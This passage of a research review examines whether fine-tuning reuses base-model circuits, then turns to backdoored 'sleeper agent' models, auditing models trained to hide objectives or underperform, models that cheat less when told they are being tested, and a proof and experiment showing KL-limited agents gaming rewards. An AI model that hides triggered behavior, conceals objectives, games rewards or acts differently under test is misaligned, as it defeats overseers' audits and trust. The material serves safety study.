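The toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. DPO had slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the network. Just over half pushed less toward toxicity than before, and the rest pushed more, which left a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Patching all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. The excess is unsurprising, because the groups leave out every neuron that pushed more toward toxicity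 after DPO.

In both studies, DPO lowered toxicity by slightly adjusting a representation the model already had. This is roughly what one would expect if training reweights texts the base model could already produce. But avoiding a swear word takes little planning, so toxicity is a poor test for learned search.

### Wrappers and enlarged circuits

Earlier work found similar reuse in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and usually has no KL penalty. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small transformers with a known ability, such as counting how often one letter appears in a string. They then fine-tuned these models to count a different letter. In some of the data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a network could answer correctly by adding a constant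 to its old count.

The networks often learned a thin addition of this kind, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. It was usually confined to a few weights or neurons late in the network. The old ability returned when the researchers removed those weights, or after a few steps of training on the original task.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL term explains why DPO spread its changes across many layers while ordinary fine-tuning produced local wrappers, but they did not test this by training without the term. The KL term penalizes changes in output probabilities, so it doesn't directly prevent a large change in a few weights.

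Fine-tuning can also enlarge an existing circuit. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, told Llama-7B what each of seven boxes held, then asked what was in one of them. The model was right 66% of the time, and 72 attention heads were enough to reproduce this accuracy. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

In the arithmetic models, the original 72 heads alone reached 72 to 73% accuracy, almost nine-tenths of the full models' accuracy. They still worked by passing along the correct box's position in the text. But when Prakash and colleagues searched these models for the circuit again, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the original circuit and added about a hundred heads to it.

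### A circuit for following misleading hints

These studies compare models before and after training. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed a mechanism through several stages of training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong option. Hints included a user saying "I think the answer is B," a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, and an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. A model caves if it answers correctly without the hint but chooses the wrong option with it.

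The researchers used activation patching to reset attention heads to the outputs they had without the hint. In three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads reversed 69 to 92% of the caving across four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Some of the important heads mainly attended to the letter of the hinted option, while others had a large effect on the answer without attending to that letter. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the effect was spread across more heads.

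Much of this mechanism was already present in the base models, which often followed hints in plain text. When Gupta and colleagues copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into the tuned model, its caving hardly changed, so changes to those weights didn't explain the difference between the models. In plain text, tuning significantly lowered caving in four of six model families.

Results look different in chat format because most of the base models rarely answer correctly in it, so they have few chances to cave. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints. In chat format, the fine-tuned model caved at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads reversed 54 to 73% of this caving.

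They then examined two open training pipelines, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, in which a stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers follows DPO. In 12 of 13 comparisons, across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, hints had a stronger effect after this last stage. To find out why, the researchers swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after the stage. For hints in which a user suggests an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's hint effect 61 to 73% of the way to the other's.

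Swapping attention in 20 random sets of six layers, chosen to exclude the layers with the most important heads, moved the effect less than 30% of the way in either pipeline. In an earlier round of controls, random sets in Tulu-3 that included one of those layers moved it 63 to 74% of the way, so the change may also act through that layer. The researchers ran these swaps only in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The circuit has a modest role when models write free-form answers.

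The last stage rewards correct answers, so the greater response to misleading hints is probably a side effect. The posterior formula can't predict such an effect on prompts that never appear in training.

### Following the prompt instead of memory

In an earlier study, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (September 2026) compared nine training runs that started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They gave each model passages that contradicted facts it remembered, for example by placing a landmark in the wrong city, and checked whether it answered from the passage or from memory. On questions like those in the training data, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 59% to 96%.

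The researchers searched six of the tuned models for the eight heads, out of 336, that mattered most for this task. In each model, seven or eight of these heads were also in the starting model's top eight. None of them were among the eight heads that mattered most for recalling facts without a passage, so the overlap is not simply because the same few heads matter for every task.

They also computed a direction in the starting model's activations that separated answers based on the passage from answers based on memory. Subtracting it from the DPO model's activations removed most of the gain from training, although the model also gave neither answer more often. On one set of questions, adding the direction to the starting model raised its use of the passage from 47% to 57%. DPO raised it to 76%, so adding the direction reproduced about 35% of DPO's gain.

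The remaining 65% could come from the same machinery in a form that one direction can't capture, or from something new. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that their measurements can't rule out new computation elsewhere. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the machinery may not have come from pretraining.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Different kinds of training may preserve different amounts of a model's original circuits. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and looked for the attention heads it used. They identified a circuit of 297 heads in the original model. At the highest scores on the new task, reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of this circuit than supervised fine-tuning did.

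Another of their comparisons allows an estimate of the overlap expected by chance. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a circuit of about 265 heads, which included 52% of the original circuit. After reinforcement learning, the circuit had about 296 heads and included 68%. Since the model has only 576 heads, random circuits of these sizes would include 46% and 51% of the original. The overlap was therefore only slightly above chance after supervised fine-tuning, but clearly above it after reinforcement learning. Searching the unchanged model twice would show how much of the apparent loss comes from the search method.

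The study used one model and started reinforcement learning from the supervised version, so it tests the effect of adding reinforcement learning to supervised training. Reinforcement learning may have restored some of the retained heads after supervised training dropped them.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that the model that kept more of its original circuit had outputs that diverged further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This is evidence against treating a small KL divergence as a sign of small internal changes. They used no KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so the result also weakens the idea that the penalty is what preserves existing circuits.

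*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, September 2025) compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each pair consisted of a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and the same model after further training. In three pairs, the further training was online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it writes during training. This training used either PPO or GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. The fourth pair used DPO.

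The researchers estimated how much removing each connection between the model's components would change its loss. They called the average size of these estimates activation intensity, and used entropy to measure how varied the estimates were. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for the longest portion of each answer that fit in memory.

| Model pair | Further training | Change in activation intensity | Entropy before and after |
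|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +13% | 0.14, 0.32 |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% | 0.17, 0.27 |
| Distilled-Qwen | GRPO | +15% | 0.16, 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.11, 0.13 |

The pattern was less consistent on shorter portions. With DPO, intensity rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others, and entropy fell slightly for the longest portions on a set of college problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own varied answers has to use pathways that supervised training left inactive, while DPO trains on a more fixed set of preference pairs. That may be right, but their measures don't identify what any pathway does. Each estimate multiplies a component's output by a gradient, so it can grow without any new computation.

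DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same target posterior when they use the same base model, reward and β. Only one pair here used DPO, and its base model and data differed from the others', so the models had different targets. These results therefore don't show whether the two methods reach the same distribution through different internal changes. A fair test would start both methods from the same checkpoint, use the same preferences, and compare the internals only after checking that the outputs match.

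### Changing weights or selecting samples

A developer can also filter a model's answers by score, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, a forum post, argues that RLHF doesn't seem worse than such filtering. A commenter objected that the two methods can have different side effects even when they raise the score equally. Suppose a network has partly separate mechanisms for telling the truth and for pleasing raters. Training could strengthen only the second and break the correlation between them, whereas filtering samples from the original distribution, where that correlation still holds.

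The commenter illustrated this with two correlated Gaussian variables, where X is an answer's score from a rater and Y is its truthfulness. In the base model, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Selecting answers with X = 3 gives an average Y of 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. If training instead raises the mean of X to 3 and changes nothing else, the average Y stays at 0, even though the average score has risen just as much.

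Exact convergence to the posterior would remove this difference. With reward X and β = 1/3, the posterior multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(3X). For these variables, that moves the mean of X to 3 and the mean of Y to 1.5, and leaves their correlation unchanged. The KL divergence from the base model is 4.5 nats, compared with 6 nats if only X's mean moves, because X and Y are correlated in the base model. Both distributions have an expected reward of 3, so the objective J is 3 − 4.5/3 = 1.5 for the posterior and 3 − 6/3 = 1 when only X's mean moves.

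KL-regularized training may not match Bayesian conditioning if the network can't represent the posterior. If training can change only the mean of X, the best mean at β = 1/3 is 2.25, which gives a J of about 1.13 and doesn't improve truthfulness. Another commenter described a network that divides its attention among several modules, some better at persuasion and others at truth. Rewarding persuasion shifts all its attention to the most persuasive module. Someone replied that, with a KL penalty, this difference from conditioning can arise only because the network can't produce the posterior. Real training can also stop before it reaches a posterior that the network could represent.

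Filtering and the posterior can also have different target distributions, and the posterior may then be riskier. One participant imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one adversarial sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000, so a random choice among them picks the bad one about once in 10,000 tries. At β = 20, the posterior multiplies the bad sentence's probability by exp(5,000) and produces it almost every time. Training that works correctly would still give this result, because it follows from the formula and the reward the developer supplied.

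One result from Gupta and Gupta resembles the Gaussian example. GRPO raised their model's score on ordinary question answering from 0.44 to 0.56, but across four runs the model's tendency to follow the passage over its memory rose by only 0.006 on average. This doesn't establish that filtering the original model's answers to the same score would have improved both, because the researchers didn't test that and the two measurements used different questions.

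### Reuse and the conditioning view

If fine-tuning works like conditioning, then putting suitable text in a base model's prompt should have some of the same effects. Gupta, Zhang and Jin's study of hints provides a partial test. Without changing the base model's weights, they placed eight ordinary turns of dialogue before each question. On questions where a tuned model had switched to the hinted answer, the base model's rate of choosing that answer rose from 22% to 69%. In a larger set, resetting six of the heads they identified reversed about half of the switching that the dialogue caused.

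When the researchers wrote the same eight texts without chat roles, the hints had no more effect than with no added text. So evidence that the text was a conversation with an assistant activated much of the machinery that fine-tuning activates. This is the strongest support for the conditioning view in these studies. The match is incomplete, though, because the prompted and tuned models differ in how often they answer correctly without a hint.

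Some base models already prepare for a rhyme before they reach the end of a line, and fine-tuning could preserve or strengthen that ability. If researchers find the same attention heads before and after fine-tuning, the model may still be doing conditioned prediction. Or training may have turned the predictor's machinery for modelling helpful agents into an agent, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues raised. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test whether the reused components form a goal-directed circuit.

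These experiments also had little chance of finding search, because recalling the contents of a box or following a hint requires little or no look-ahead. Most of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and some of the training was short (Gupta and Gupta ran GRPO for 200 steps). Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3 and found that its final training stage left the effect of hints unchanged. But that stage changed the weights only 1/45 as much as in the 8-billion-parameter version, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of heavier reinforcement learning in large models.

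## Models with a planted trigger or objective: what agreement on outputs can miss

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives every answer the same probability as the posterior does, on every input it will ever receive. Its users then have no reason to care whether the network predicts, searches or pursues a goal. A language model affects the world only through its output tokens, which people read and programs execute. If an internal search led to a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, a lookup table with the same probabilities would give that answer just as often. Likewise, someone who needed only the outputs could swap one of the two matched parity networks for the other.

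The argument also covers a model that matches the posterior closely, but not exactly, on every input. If the KL divergence on an input is at most ε nats, the probability of any kind of answer differs from the posterior's by at most √(ε/2). This holds for any mechanism, including one that searches. At ε = 0.0001, a harmful kind of answer can be at most 0.7 percentage points more likely than under the posterior. Divergences add up over a conversation, so 100 replies could differ by 0.01 nats in total, which raises the limit to about 7 percentage points.

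This defense applies only to the network's present weights. Two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same further training, because each training step depends on the weights as well as the outputs. More importantly, nobody can check every input. Korbak and colleagues show that training minimizes a divergence from the posterior, but that divergence is an average, so it can be low even if the network fails completely on a few prompts.

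### What a low average leaves open

A model could match the posterior exactly on all but one prompt in a million, and on that prompt always give an answer to which the posterior assigns a probability of 10⁻⁹. The divergence on that prompt is the natural logarithm of 10⁹, about 20.7 nats, which adds about 0.00002 nats to the average over all prompts. At β = 0.25, this lowers the objective J by about 0.000005.

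For comparison, the transformer that Agarwal and colleagues trained to track hidden Markov models was, on average, about 0.0001 nats from the exact posterior. That average would still allow this kind of failure on about one prompt in 200,000.

It takes many random prompts to find such a failure. If it occurs on one prompt in a million, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which drops to 5% only when n is about three million. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates.

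| Share of prompts with the trigger | Added average divergence (nats) | Random prompts needed to meet it with 95% probability | Expected occurrences in a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00002 | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00000002 | 3 billion | 1 |

Testers also have to recognize the answer as a failure. They can do better than these figures if they have some idea what to look for, but much worse if the trigger is a secret password. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible passwords of ten tokens. A password that never appears in training has no effect on J, so the KL penalty can't discourage the behavior it triggers.

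### Backdoors that survive safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately built models with backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). These models behaved normally unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which switched them to harmful behavior. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might write secure programs but insert vulnerabilities when the prompt mentions a certain date.

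*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that provoke unsafe behavior and train the model not to produce it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behavior instead of removing it.

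The same gap in the objective helps explain why a backdoor can survive training that never includes its trigger. Adversarial training can also make a backdoor harder to find if it covers prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself. Suppose a model misbehaves on its trigger and on similar phrases, and these make up one prompt in 10,000. If training removes the behavior only on the similar phrases, the rate might fall to one in a million. The average divergence from the posterior then falls by a factor of 100, but a tester needs about three million random prompts, instead of 30,000, to be likely to see the misbehavior.

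A learned association between a trigger and a kind of output is enough for a backdoor, without any search or goal. So although the sleeper-agent experiments show that ordinary outputs can look safe while a harmful behavior remains, they don't show that the behavior involves planning.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also built probes that detect when a sleeper agent switches to its harmful behavior. Such a probe could raise an alarm during use, when someone's prompt contains the trigger. It would help less before release if no test prompt contains the trigger.

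### An auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to conceal this objective. They then tested whether people could find the objective without knowing what it was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found it.

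Two techniques from that work need no access to activations. An investigator can mark the next turn as the user's and let the model write it, or remove the chat format and give the model plain text to continue. A model that has learned to hide something when it writes as the assistant may still reveal it in these settings. If developers have checked the match with the posterior only on ordinary chats, they don't know whether it holds in these settings too.

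In a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only prompt the models and read their outputs could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. Neither game gives a reliable general success rate, because human auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer.

### Success rates across 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained half of the models on 3,000 chats that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown that behavior.

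The researchers then trained the models not to confess. They trained half with supervised fine-tuning on answers that revealed nothing, and the rest with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalizes answers in which the model confessed.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers usually gave it one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the planted behavior. They ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

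| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Many answers with forced openings | No | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the target | No | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | No | 58.0% |

For the three best tools, another language model wrote varied prompts and ran the target on all of them. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat. The investigator often didn't use them, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never tried that tool.

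Five tools read or changed activations. They included sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. Whether these tools helped depended on how the target had learned its behavior and how the researchers had trained it not to confess:

- For models that learned from documents and had supervised training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
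- For models that learned from chats and had the same training against confession, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools.
- For models with KTO training, the tools lowered the rate by between 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

The hardest targets were trained on chats and then with KTO. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

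Reading internals helped greatly in some cases. One model trained on documents expressed skepticism about AI regulation only when a user discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this behavior in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in eight with sparse autoencoders and in 14 with activation oracles. But it found the behavior in 15 runs by generating many answers with forced openings, which required no access to activations.

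The model that praised Anthropic's researchers comes closest to having a backdoor, because its behavior depends on who the user claims to be. The tools that used activations didn't help find this behavior. Several of them read activations on 50 general prompts, where a behavior with a narrow trigger may leave little to find. But when the model wrote user messages, it produced some from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

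These rates also depend on the investigator's skill. In models that cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, sparse autoencoders revealed features for competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have found more with the same evidence.

A correct guess describes what a model does, which Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioral objective. It doesn't show that the network represents an outcome and selects outputs to bring it about. Some of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm over a conversation, could be simple learned patterns that don't involve representing an outcome.

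### Suppressing a planted objective

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports complete suppression on an easier problem. The researchers planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's obsolete theory of planetary motion, and inserting support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity.

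The researchers used features from a panel of other language models to reconstruct the target's activations. The panel models lacked the planted objective, so whatever the shared features could not reconstruct should contain traces of it. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on this remainder and found features that were on average 5.2 to 21.8 times as active when the objective appeared as in matched controls. Suppressing the signal lowered the expression of the objectives from 1 to 0, averaged over all six combinations of model and objective. Suppressing it only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

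The intervention is good evidence that the signal affects the output. But the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each objective, using transcripts in which that objective was already visible. An auditor who doesn't know the objective, or can't trigger it, has no such transcripts. The intervention also failed when applied at the prompt, so it provides no evidence that these features encoded a plan before the answer began. Because the researchers suppressed each objective without redirecting the model toward another, the experiment doesn't identify a goal-directed circuit.

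### From planted behavior to ordinary training

Researchers planted all of these triggers and objectives. The experiments show that a network can contain such behavior and that tests can miss it, but they don't estimate how often ordinary training produces it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that RLHF and adversarial testing are not robust to deceptive agents, and cites the sleeper-agent paper. That paper gives evidence about how planted behavior persists, not about how often a deceptive goal arises.

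The detection rates may not carry over either. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behavior easier to find. In work they cite by Minder and colleagues, an AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than methods based on prompting did. Preference training can spread small changes through many layers, as in the studies of toxicity, and those changes may be harder to interpret. On the other hand, the models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, and an ordinary model might not be.

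Tests can also mislead when their prompts differ from those in real use. If a model behaves differently whenever it appears to be under test, the condition that triggers its untested behavior is common in use but absent from the tests, so adding more test prompts won't help. Monitoring the model in use could catch what tests miss, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

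A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how much a model's behavior can depend on whether the prompt mentions a test. On a task designed to tempt AI agents to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one unusual task, but it involves a difference that nobody is known to have planted. It doesn't show a departure from the posterior, because the posterior could also favor less cheating when the prompt includes the added line.

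Anthropic has looked for the same effect in activations. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, based on readings of the model's internals. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

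### A small divergence from an imperfect predictor

A model can match its posterior and still be dangerous if the base model gives some probability to dangerous behavior and the reward favors it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with an idealized base model, a Bayesian predictor that has observed trusted people and estimates what they would do next. The KL penalty only keeps an agent close to this predictor, whereas developers want the agent to stay close to the people.

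The difference matters because KL divergences don't combine as ordinary distances do. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, the predictor gives it a probability of 1%, and the agent takes it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the predictor is about 0.01 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite because the agent sometimes takes an action that has zero probability for them.

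Cohen and colleagues prove that a capable agent can exploit this gap. Their predictor considers every computer program that could describe the people's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. Each additional bit of length halves a program's initial weight. The main steps of the proof are:

1. Take any program that has predicted the people well, and choose an event that has not yet happened.
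2. Add code that leaves the program unchanged until the event, then makes it search for actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. Because the event has never happened, the old and new programs have made identical predictions, so no observation so far can favor the old one.
4. If the added code takes Δ bits, the modified programs together keep at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the predictor's weight.

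An agent that follows the modified program after the event therefore diverges from the predictor by at most Δ bits in total. Roughly,

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program for something. U is the reward, E is the event, v is the level of reward that the agent aims for, and ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the fixed code, including the search.

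This bound doesn't grow with the time the agent spends acting. If the added code took 1,000 bits, the total would be at most about 693 nats. Over a million actions, the average would be less than 0.0007 nats per action, even if the agent pursued reward in ways that the trusted people never would. More observations of those people hardly help, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

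The modified program resembles a sleeper agent, since it acts normally until a trigger and then searches for reward. Nobody has to plant it, because the predictor gives it some probability as a description of the people. The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and a small divergence exists, but not that training will find one or that a network that learns one will run a search.

### The silent teacher

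Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a dialogue, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's. A classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each dialogue ended at 256 tokens. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per dialogue, instead of penalizing divergence at a fixed rate.

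The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty turns. The student then gave empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agents used much of their KL budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to silence, so further empty turns added very little KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee silence but often achieved it.

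If the base model would produce a behavior with probability p, making it certain requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) nats from the base model. A limit of 10 nats is enough for behavior that the base model would show once in about 22,000 dialogues, and 20 nats is enough for once in about 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the human source of the training text than from the base model that imitated it.

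In longer dialogues with the same total budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20 nats, although the average divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a predictor into a simple pattern that people rarely follow with only a small KL penalty, but it doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The theorem relies on reward maximization being simple, whereas silence is simple for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral and their training method were too weak for a direct test. They did only seven training runs and discarded one because its agent earned too little reward. They measured only outputs and rewards, so we can't tell from the results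 whether the agents searched internally.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a "pessimistic" predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any well-supported description of the trusted people gives it. If three such descriptions give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero, the predictor gives it zero, and an agent with a finite KL budget cannot take it. Because the predictor uses the lowest probability for each action, its probabilities can sum to less than one. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description is among the well-supported ones, an agent within a given KL budget of this predictor is also within that budget of the trusted people. Computing the predictor exactly is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it for a language model.
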